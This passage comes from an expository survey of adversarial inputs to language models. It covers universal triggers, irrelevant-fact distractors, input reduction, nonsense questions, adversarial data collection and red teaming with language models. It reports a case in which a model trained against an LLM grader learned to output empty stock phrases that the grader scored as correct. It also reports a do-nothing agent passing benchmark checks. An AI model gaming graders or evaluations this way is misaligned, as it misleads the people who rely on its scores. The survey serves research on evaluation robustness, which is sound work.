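The SNLI triggers are more doubtful. Adding "nobody" to "Two men are sitting down" makes an ungrammatical sentence that some readers would take as a denial. If so, "contradiction" is a reasonable answer. This can't explain the whole result, since "championship" did about as much damage, and it doesn't deny anything and would look like a stray word in front of most sentences.

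Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, made triggers that sound more like English. Their method uses a program that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, and searches over the numbers instead of the words. It runs 256 searches and picks a trigger that greatly lowers accuracy and to which GPT-2 assigns a high probability. An eight-word trigger cut accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. A trigger of the same length made with the older method cut it to 2.85%.

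Human raters found the new triggers more natural in 77.78% of comparisons with the old ones. When the researchers attached the new triggers to real text, raters judged the result natural 44.27% of the time, compared with 22.84% for the old triggers and 83.11% for text without a trigger. So the new triggers would be harder to spot, but still noticeable.

But a natural phrase also has a meaning, which can change the correct label, and the raters judged only how natural the text was. One trigger for entailment pairs mentioned some women taking a photo the previous month, and it reduced accuracy to zero. If the second sentence now includes that claim, the first sentence no longer supports all of it, and "neither" may be the right answer. Gibberish is less likely to cause this problem. Song, Yu and colleagues mention parallel work by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, who designed natural triggers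 for fact-checking models and tried to keep the label consistent.

The problem is worse in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), which allows sentiment words in its triggers. One of its triggers for positive reviews is a three-word insult ending in "garbage". The best triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as little as 4%, but a reader could fairly call an insult followed by praise a mixed review.

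Arockiaraj and colleagues also retrained a model on negative reviews with praise added in front, repeatedly searching for new triggers. Its accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 49%, and its accuracy without triggers rose slightly. However, the test sets contained only negative reviews, the label under attack, so a model that had learned to ignore genuine praise would also do well.

### Do irrelevant facts confuse reasoning models?

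Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which should give them a chance to notice irrelevant sentences. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025). Searching for attacks on a reasoning model is slow and expensive, so they attacked DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without extended reasoning, and then tried the successful attacks on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

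In one study, GPT-4o added text before or after each problem and revised it up to 20 times to try to make DeepSeek V3 answer incorrectly. This worked on 574 of the 1,618 problems V3 had originally solved. Of those altered problems, 114 also appeared to make DeepSeek R1 answer incorrectly.

The researchers then checked the apparent failures by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly, which leaves roughly 55 confirmed errors out of 114.

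From these cases, the researchers took three additions that could follow any problem: some advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a possible answer. When they tried all three on 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The 4.5% includes every problem where at least one of the additions produced an error.

The evidence from these three additions is weaker than it looks, because testing each problem with all three gives the model three chances to fail. If R1 made random errors on 1.5% of attempts, it would get at least one of three attempts wrong on 4.4% of problems without any attack. Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true rate without an attack is probably lower than 4.4%. Used alone, the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, but on 225 problems each increase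 amounts to only a few extra mistakes.

In the paper's detailed results, adding the cat fact did not increase R1's chance of a wrong answer, but it raised that chance by about a quarter for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The abstract, however, reports that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The additions also made some answers longer, which costs more money even when the answer is right. R1's response was more than twice its original length 16.2% of the time, compared with 9.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini. Some of this is ordinary variation, since the length of a reasoning model's response varies even when the input is the same.

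### When the extra fact might matter

Writing a clearly irrelevant fact is harder than it seems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reprints an example from 2023. Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the problem is to find Jessica's current age, which is 24. According to the added sentence, twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. This doesn't affect the answer, but it implies that he was 14 when Claire was born, so a careful reader might wonder whether the problem contains a mistake.

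*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, added misleading facts to school mathematics problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models' accuracy fell much further. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a new version of the test, run on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an extra fact for each of 945 problems. The models' accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified the facts by whether a reasonable person might use them, and labeled only 117 as irrelevant. One of the rejected facts gave the weight that bags had held the previous season, 8 kilograms, in a problem that also gave their current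 weight. On the 117 problems with irrelevant facts, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The test had only 117 problems, so it could have missed a small effect. The sorting was also uncertain, since GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the facts and a second model kept 36%, though the drop was statistically insignificant with either selection. Even so, most of the apparent failures seem to have come from facts that could reasonably have changed the answer. This is probably also true of the 2024 result, because GPT-4o was tested both times and did well once the ambiguous facts were removed.

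### Longer and more misleading additions

Models have more trouble with longer additions written to resemble the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to 11 existing tests, which cover mathematics, questions about documents, the use of tools, and behaviour such as social bias. They took random documents and random conversations from other collections, and had a language model write distractors that resembled each question. Nobody selected the additions to fool a particular model. These are the average scores of three large models:

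| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Distractor resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

Lee and colleagues report a fall of up to 80% in overall score, but this figure depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The 80% fall is for a small model whose score on one tool-use test drops from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, that model's overall score falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

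The effect also varies greatly by task. Distractors resembling the question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 on one set of questions about documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. In a document task, a convincing false document can look like evidence. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped to solve a problem, but that filter doesn't check whether a distractor gave the model a good reason to change its answer.

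They also argue that random text alone can make models behave badly, citing a fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a social bias test from 94.0 to 60.5. But the model scored 60.5 with distractors written to resemble the question, and 90.0 with random documents.

When distractors were present, the models became less accurate as their reasoning got longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also studies this, using a very simple task. The model is told that you have an apple and an orange and that, according to a friend's riddle, there is a 61% probability that they are of two particular varieties. It then has to say how many fruits you have. A longer chain of reasoning gives it more opportunity to use the irrelevant 61% figure.

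Reasoning models are still less affected by distracting text than ordinary ones. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting facts to mathematics problems in Bengali. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 points, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 but used about five times as many tokens.

Larger models also lose less accuracy when the added text contains an error. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions containing a mathematical mistake. Accuracy fell by 58% for Ministral 3B and 56% for Gemma 3 4B, both small models, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the largest Qwen3 model tested. This task is arguably harder than ignoring an irrelevant fact, because the model has to reject a statement that bears directly on the problem.

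The extra text can be another legitimate problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gave open models several unrelated mathematics problems to solve in order in one prompt, and the models became less accurate on the later problems.

### How an irrelevant sentence does its damage

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, to see why irrelevant text lowers their scores. In one example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowers the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop caused by a false statement that the capital is Munich.

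Researchers traced part of the damage to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When an irrelevant sentence about computers is added, these heads take more information from it and less from the question, then add support for words related to computers. The correct answer, "Berlin", loses support mainly because less information arrives from the question, not because the added sentence directly reduces its support.

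Preventing about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from using the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. The models could still make good use of helpful text, because mostly different heads handle it. The experiment covered only small models without extended reasoning, so larger ones may work differently.

Training can also help, and some newer results are more encouraging than Jia and Liang's. For *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues built artificial mathematics problems in which they controlled exactly how much irrelevant information appeared. Training on strongly distracting problems made the models more accurate, both on problems similar to those in training and on different ones.

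Whether training on distractors helps a model depends on the training method. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on questions with distractors, then tested it with distractors resembling the question. Training it to imitate worked answers lowered its average score from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding it for correct final answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised the score to 33.4. The training and test distractors came from different sources, so the model could not have improved just by memorising them. But Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to make the question-like distractors for training and testing, and an attacker could use a different one.

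## Why do models give confident answers to nonsense and fragments?

The distracting sentences in the last section were added to a real question. An attacker can also leave the model with no real question, by cutting words until nothing meaningful remains or by submitting nonsense from the start. A rubbish input is a text that a person would not label but a model labels with high confidence. The name comes from image research, where Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2015 that pure noise sometimes got a confident label. AddAny's gibberish doesn't count as a rubbish input, because the passage, the question and the right answer were still there.

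When a classifier confidently labels a meaningless fragment, the error is in the confidence. Suppose somebody cuts the film review from earlier down to "of a", and the classifier labels it "negative" with 95% confidence. "Positive" would be no better, but 95% confidence should mean that about 95 in 100 such texts are negative. Since "of a" turns up in good and bad reviews alike, the confidence should be near 50% if half of all reviews are negative. Such errors matter in practice because many systems pass only the low-confidence cases to a person.

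The broad definition, f(x) ≠ o(x), covers rubbish inputs only if o(x) can be "no label". Many models cannot output "no label", so low confidence is the closest they can get.

### Deleting the words that matter least

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) made rubbish inputs from real ones. They were studying a common way to explain a model's decision, which highlights the words whose removal most lowers the model's confidence. If those words drive the decision, deleting all the others should leave a short text that still makes sense.

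Their method, input reduction, scores each word much as the synonym attack does, by how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls without that word. The program then works in a loop:

1. It scores every word, using the gradient to estimate all the scores at once.
2. It deletes the word with the lowest score.
3. If the model's answer is still the same, it starts again with the shorter text. If the answer has changed, it stops and keeps the last version that worked.

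To find even shorter texts, the program can follow several versions at once and try deleting any of the five least important words.

One example uses a passage about where two American football teams practised. The Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Words are removed from the question while the passage stays unchanged. The model gives separate confidence scores for where its answer begins and ends.

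| Word deleted | What remains of the question | Confidence (start, end) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 90%, 89% |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 92%, 88% |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 91%, 88% |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 92%, 89% |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 94%, 90% |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 93%, 90% |
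| Where | did practice Super? | 40%, 50% |

The model answers "Stanford University" every time. "Broncos" is the only word that identifies the team in the question, but the program ranked it least important and deleted it first. In another example, a question about how the inventor Tesla spent an investor's money shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 78% to 91%.

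Feng and colleagues did this for SQuAD, for SNLI (where they shortened only the second sentence) and for VQA, a set of questions about pictures. The texts shrank to an average of 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) reports that questions in a later version of SQuAD average 11 to 12 tokens. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

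For each task, crowd workers then tried 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the whole text and another saw the fragment. The last column shows how people did on new fragments, made after the model was retrained as described below.

| Task | Human score, whole text | Human score, fragment | Human score, fragment after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
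| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragments lack the information to support any label. That is a little too strong for SNLI, where people averaged 47% across the three labels, compared with 33% for blind guessing, so some fragments evidently still held a clue. But only the model kept its original answer on every fragment.

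The retraining taught the models to be unsure about fragments. It maximised

Σ log f_y(x) + λ Σ H(f(x̃)).

The first sum runs over whole texts x and rewards f_y(x), the model's confidence in the right answer y. The second runs over fragments x̃ and rewards entropy, H, which is highest when the model spreads its confidence evenly. With three labels, the entropy is 1.10 for an even split and 0.11 for a split of 98%, 1% and 1%. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims.

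The remedy changed accuracy on whole texts by less than a point. The average fragment grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA. The question about Tesla could now be cut only to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence fell to 52%. Retraining on randomly cut texts of the same length had no such effect. The remedy therefore works, but it is far from complete, since the model still labels two-word fragments on SNLI.

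### Overconfidence or real cues?

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for high confidence in the right label on real texts and includes no texts that deserve no label, so the model doesn't learn to be less confident on them. Too much training doesn't seem to be the cause, because input reduction worked about as well on copies of the model saved early in training. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports the same fault in newer models, which kept their answers with high confidence after the researchers sorted a sentence's words alphabetically.

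The other explanation is that the fragments contain real evidence. The trigger word "nobody", for example, is a clue that an SNLI pair is a contradiction. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found that on many of the language tasks they tried, BERT-based classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct answers when the words were randomly shuffled. They attribute this to simple cues, such as the sentiment of individual words. A person could often label a shuffled film review too, so relying on such cues is sometimes reasonable.

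The most direct test of this explanation comes from images. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) define overinterpretation as a classifier finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and blacked out all but the 5% of pixels that best supported the classifier's answer. One classifier's accuracy was 92.5% on both the whole pictures and these remnants, while four people who tried 100 of the remnants averaged 19.2%.

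Carter and colleagues then trained new classifiers only on remnants and tested them on remnants of new pictures, where they also scored 92.5%. Overconfidence can't explain this accuracy, because it doesn't make answers correct. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, a classifier trained on 10% of the pixels scored 71.4%, compared with about 77% for one trained on all of them. The pixels that were enough to get the answer "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table.

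However, the choice of pixels in this test may give away the answer, because the program chose them to suit the answer of the first classifier, which had seen the whole picture. The new classifiers' scores are suspiciously close to the first one's. A random choice of pixels can't give away the answer in this way, and classifiers trained on a random 5% still scored about 50%, five times the rate of blind guessing. So the dataset does contain cues that survive in tiny fragments, but they may be weaker than the 92.5% score suggests.

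Input reduction can't separate the two explanations for text, because it only keeps fragments that preserve the model's original answer. A better test would cut every text by a fixed rule that ignores the model's answer, then compare the model's accuracy on the fragments with its confidence. Suppose a model with two equally common labels classifies 60% of the fragments correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The cues raise accuracy 10 points above guessing, and the 35-point gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence. Retraining on the same fragments would show whether they hold more information than the model was using. An empty input is a useful extra check because it contains no cues.

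Both explanations seem to apply to current models that take images as well as text. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from image questions and found that frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. That remaining accuracy must therefore come from the wording of the questions or, for multiple-choice items, from lucky guesses. But the models also described the missing images and reasoned from those descriptions, which nothing in the wording can justify.

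Models can also answer a fragment correctly by reasoning well. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave 12 reasoning models the answer options without the question. Some correct answers came from shallow tricks, such as picking the odd one out, but others came from recalling facts and eliminating options.

### When the question changes and the answer does not

Fragments are an imperfect test because it is unclear what a model should do with text that nobody would write. Welbl and colleagues instead used complete questions to look for undersensitivity, where the meaning of the input changes a great deal but the answer wrongly stays the same. Jia and Liang had called this fault overstability, but they tested for it by adding to the passage rather than altering the question.

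In one example, a passage describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. BERT correctly answers a question about the fort's new name with 98% confidence. When asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to after the attack, BERT still answers "San Mateo", with 99% confidence. The model had been trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes over 43,000 unanswerable questions, so it could have responded "no answer".

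The attack replaces names with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. It succeeds only if the model gives the same answer as before with higher confidence. With up to six replacements and 256 candidates for each replacement, name swaps worked on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer. Word swaps reached 95% with a large search.

Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful attacks of each type and found that 84% of the name swaps were valid, compared with only 51% of the word swaps. Many word swaps made the question incoherent or left the right answer unchanged. If those shares hold generally, each type of attack exposed a real error on a little under half of the questions. RoBERTa, a stronger model, was less vulnerable, and name swaps worked on 34.5% of questions.

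### Nonsense questions and current models

Recent language models differ widely in how they handle fluent nonsense. In 2026, Arena, which ranks AI models, published BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms but make no sense. Across 88 model configurations, the share of questions that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, GPT-5.4 reached 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 37%, down from 48% for its predecessor. All of these models now have successors.

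Three language models graded the responses and agreed about 80% of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also being ranked, so the exact ranking deserves some caution, but grading errors are very unlikely to explain a range that wide. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that training on reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they get without checking whether it makes sense.

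Confidence scores are little help in spotting more ordinary bad questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on real Reddit questions, half of which rested on a false assumption. In random pairs of one sound and one flawed question, the sound one had the higher confidence score only 49% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

### Graders that credit empty answers

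Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, but these graders can be fooled by a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run went wrong, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were rewarding a model whenever a grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged that its answer matched a reference answer. The model's responses soon shrank to stock opening phrases with no working and no answer, and the grader kept marking them correct. The model had learned this attack from the reward, without anyone designing it.

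The team then tried ten empty responses on five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. Each response was either one of these phrases or a single punctuation mark or space. An empty response is never correct, so the true label is certain.

| Grader | Empty responses marked correct, average | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
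| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade and to reject openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To train the grader in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked answers, cut each to its first sentence, labelled them all incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the cut answers matched the ten test responses. The grader agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't just learned to reject more answers. But most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary grading examples.

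When the grader saw only the response and the reference answer, without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. On one set of general questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Some answers are also impossible to grade without the question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a vote of five gradings was unreliable, lowering the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raising it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%.

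Graders that are ordinary programs can have the same weakness. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service tasks, mainly by checking whether a database ends up in the right state. *Establishing Best Practices* gives the example of a customer who wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

The agent should refuse, and refusing leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. The full audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

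### Does abstaining help?

Letting a model decline to answer helps only if it declines on the right inputs. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever confidence is low, but this fails on rubbish inputs. In the Tesla example, a model with a threshold of 80% would have declined the real question, where its confidence was 78%, and answered the fragment "did", where its confidence was 91%.

Training with an explicit "no answer" option works better. When Welbl and colleagues allowed a single name swap with 32 candidates, the attack worked on 70% of questions for a model trained without unanswerable questions and on 34% for one trained with them. They then added randomly altered questions, labelled "no answer", to the training data, and the success rate of their larger attack fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. The overall F1 score stayed at 76.5, but the score on unanswerable questions rose from 76.0 to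 80.7 while the score on answerable ones fell from 77.1 to 72.2.

Merely giving a model the option to decline is less effective. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added an "insufficient information" option. The best model tested, GPT-4o, chose it 38% of the time. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that an extra option can also lead models to decline problems they can solve, even when their own reasoning contains the right answer.

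An attacker can also pressure a model that normally abstains. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), models had to rate a patient's pain from a transcript that contained no usable information. Six of them abstained at least 97% of the time when the request was neutral. When prompts included claims of urgency or a suggested answer, abstention depended heavily on the exact wording. Most of the models that stopped abstaining only hedged, but two, Gemini-Flash and Llama-8B, confidently invented a score.

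A separate program can decide whether to release a model's answer to a question about an image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%. A detector that checks whether the image fits the question cut this to between 6% and 7%, though it misclassified at least 11% of the images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trained models to decline, which stopped them from answering questions about blank images. The trained models still sometimes answered when given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan, and they began refusing some questions about valid images.

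## How do people and models write adversarial inputs from scratch?

Someone who writes an adversarial input from scratch usually chooses the correct answer first and then writes text to fit it. People can do this while watching a model's answers, and language models can produce many more inputs this way. Somebody still has to check that the intended answer is correct for the finished text.

### People who write against a model

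In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to write sentences that a model would misjudge. Each worker received a short passage and a label for the new sentence: definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. These are the three SNLI labels in plainer words. After each sentence, the worker saw the model's confidence in every label. The worker kept writing until the model got one wrong or the worker reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

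In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The worker had to write a sentence that was definitely correct, and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neither", but both people who checked the sentence agreed with the worker.

Two people checked each apparent error, and a third settled any disagreement. Workers earned a bonus only for errors that the checkers confirmed. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the sentences collected so far, and the workers attacked that model in the next round.

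| Round | Model attacked | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, retrained | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | RoBERTa, retrained | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 |

The percentages are shares of all the sentences written. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages. The third added passages from news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides, which probably explains why the error rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell again.

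The checkers failed to confirm 38% of the apparent errors in the first round and 51% in the second. This rise fits the earlier calculation about judges, in which wrong labels make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. The checks seem to have worked well, because an expert who later read 500 confirmed errors from each round found only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. Nobody checked the sentences where the model's label matched the one the writer intended. Those sentences went into the training set, while the test sets contain only confirmed errors.

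The writers also changed their approach. In the first round, 38% of the confirmed errors involved numbers, dates or ages, but by the third round that share had fallen by more than half. The model may have improved with numbers, and the new kinds of passage may also have contributed.

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) used a similar procedure on a smaller scale. In each of three rounds, people wrote 1,000 messages to get past a classifier for offensive language. People who wrote offensive messages without a classifier to beat used more words from a list of offensive terms.

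### What Dynabench added

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a public website. Visitors could try to fool a model at four tasks: comparing sentences, answering questions about a passage, judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. The site showed them which words had influenced the model's answer and let them explain why the answer was wrong. Other people then checked the errors. Researchers could replace the model when a better one appeared, so the test would keep getting harder instead of going out of date.

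The sentiment project also compared workers who wrote sentences from scratch with workers who edited a sentence from a real review. The second group could change the sentence however they liked, including its meaning, because other people labelled the result. Their sentences were more varied than those written from scratch. *Dynatask* (2022) lists later uses of the platform, including one in which a language model helped people write their examples.

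Kiela and colleagues report confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% across the four tasks. Their rate for comparing sentences is 33.24%, but Nie and colleagues, whose data make up nearly all of Dynabench's 170,294 examples for that task, report an overall rate of 9.52%. The two groups must have counted differently, so the Dynabench rates are a poor guide to how easily people can fool a model.

### Do the inputs reflect one model's weaknesses?

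Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that tests built this way favour models that differ from the attacked model over models that are better. Suppose two models each get 10% of ordinary inputs wrong, but never the same ones. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first scores zero and the second scores 100%, although they are equally good. Bowman and Dahl also argue that such a test leaves out what the attacked model already does well, so it covers less of the language.

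Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found some support for this. They gave the Adversarial NLI tests to a range of models that had not trained on that data. All of them found the tests hard, which shows that the writers had found more than one model's quirks. On the second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as chance, but RoBERTa, the model the writers had attacked in those rounds, scored markedly below it. Phang and colleagues could compare only two attacked models, and they treat the result as a warning sign. They recommend testing many models and not using such a test to judge the model it was written against.

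Another concern is that a model trained on the writers' sentences might learn their style. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' sentences for testing. Models trained on the other writers' sentences scored 3 to 5 points lower on this reserved part than on the test as a whole. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but the models had probably learned some habits of the writers they trained on. The reserved sentences were apparently no harder, since models trained on none of the writers' sentences scored about the same on the reserved part as on the whole test.

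Kiela and colleagues reply that attacking several different models at once, keeping the data from older rounds and adding ordinary text should limit these problems. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more rounds would help. Three groups of workers wrote sentences about the same ten passages for 20 rounds. One group saw no model, one attacked a fixed model, and one attacked a model retrained after every round.

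| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other sentence (BLEU) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that never sees the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The last row shows how often a model could guess the label from the sentence alone, so lower is better. Workers who attacked a retrained model wrote more varied sentences, contrary to what Bowman and Dahl feared, though the differences are small. Workers who attacked a fixed model wrote slightly less varied sentences than workers who saw no model, perhaps because they could reuse what had worked before.

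Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a language model that nobody had attacked, on each group's sentences and tested it on sentences that experts had written without a model. It scored 85.8% after training on the sentences written against the retrained model, and 83.1% after training on those written without a model. This result answers part of the objection, but only for those ten passages. On two tests that used other texts, training on any of the three groups' sentences produced about the same accuracy.

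Bowman and Dahl's concern about ranking several models on a test written against only one of them still applies. To avoid this, they suggest contests that measure how hard it is to find valid errors in each model.

### A generator trained to fool a classifier

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, trained a text generator to write film reviews that readers would label one way and a classifier the other. Like the image generator described in the first section, it starts from random numbers and a chosen label. The image attack searched for suitable numbers each time, whereas Ren and colleagues trained their generator so that almost any random numbers would produce a successful attack.

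The training balances three aims:

- **Reproducing real reviews.** The generator learns to turn a review into a list of numbers and back again. A further penalty keeps these numbers close to a standard bell curve, so that random numbers from the same curve also produce readable text.
- **Fooling the classifier.** The loss falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. Calculating this requires access to the classifier's internals.
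- **Looking like the intended label.** For each label, a separate program called a discriminator learns to tell real reviews from generated ones. The generator's loss rises when the discriminator succeeds.

Ren and colleagues generated 50,000 reviews per setting to measure how often they fooled the classifier, a small neural network of a type common in industry at the time. They also read 100 per setting to judge how many were valid.

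| Reviews used for training | Discriminators | Classifier fooled | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | No | 94.3% | 12% |

A generator trained only to reproduce reviews fooled the classifier 10.3% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB, so the second aim made a large difference. But without the discriminators, most of the apparent success was false. Like the synonym attacks that "cheated", the generator could make a supposedly positive review negative by using words like "bad". Even with the discriminators, about a quarter of the reviews were invalid.

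The reviews were also less varied than the reported uniqueness figure suggests. Ren and colleagues generated a million reviews and counted more than 70% as unique, but a review could share almost 80% of its four-word sequences with another and still count as unique.

### One language model questions another

Chatbots can also fail by giving offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker could ask any question to provoke one. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Both the attacker and the chatbot were versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A smaller model, trained on conversations between people and chatbots, gave each reply a score r between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be offensive.

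Perez and colleagues tried four ways of producing questions:

1. **Sampling.** They gave the attacker a short general instruction and collected 500,000 different questions.
2. **Few-shot selection.** They added five of those questions to the instruction as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(r/0.1). A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.5.
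3. **Supervised training.** They trained the attacker to imitate the sampled questions that had worked. They went through these only once, to avoid losing variety.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The attacker wrote new questions and received a reward of −log(1 − r) for each. This is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the model produced by supervised training.

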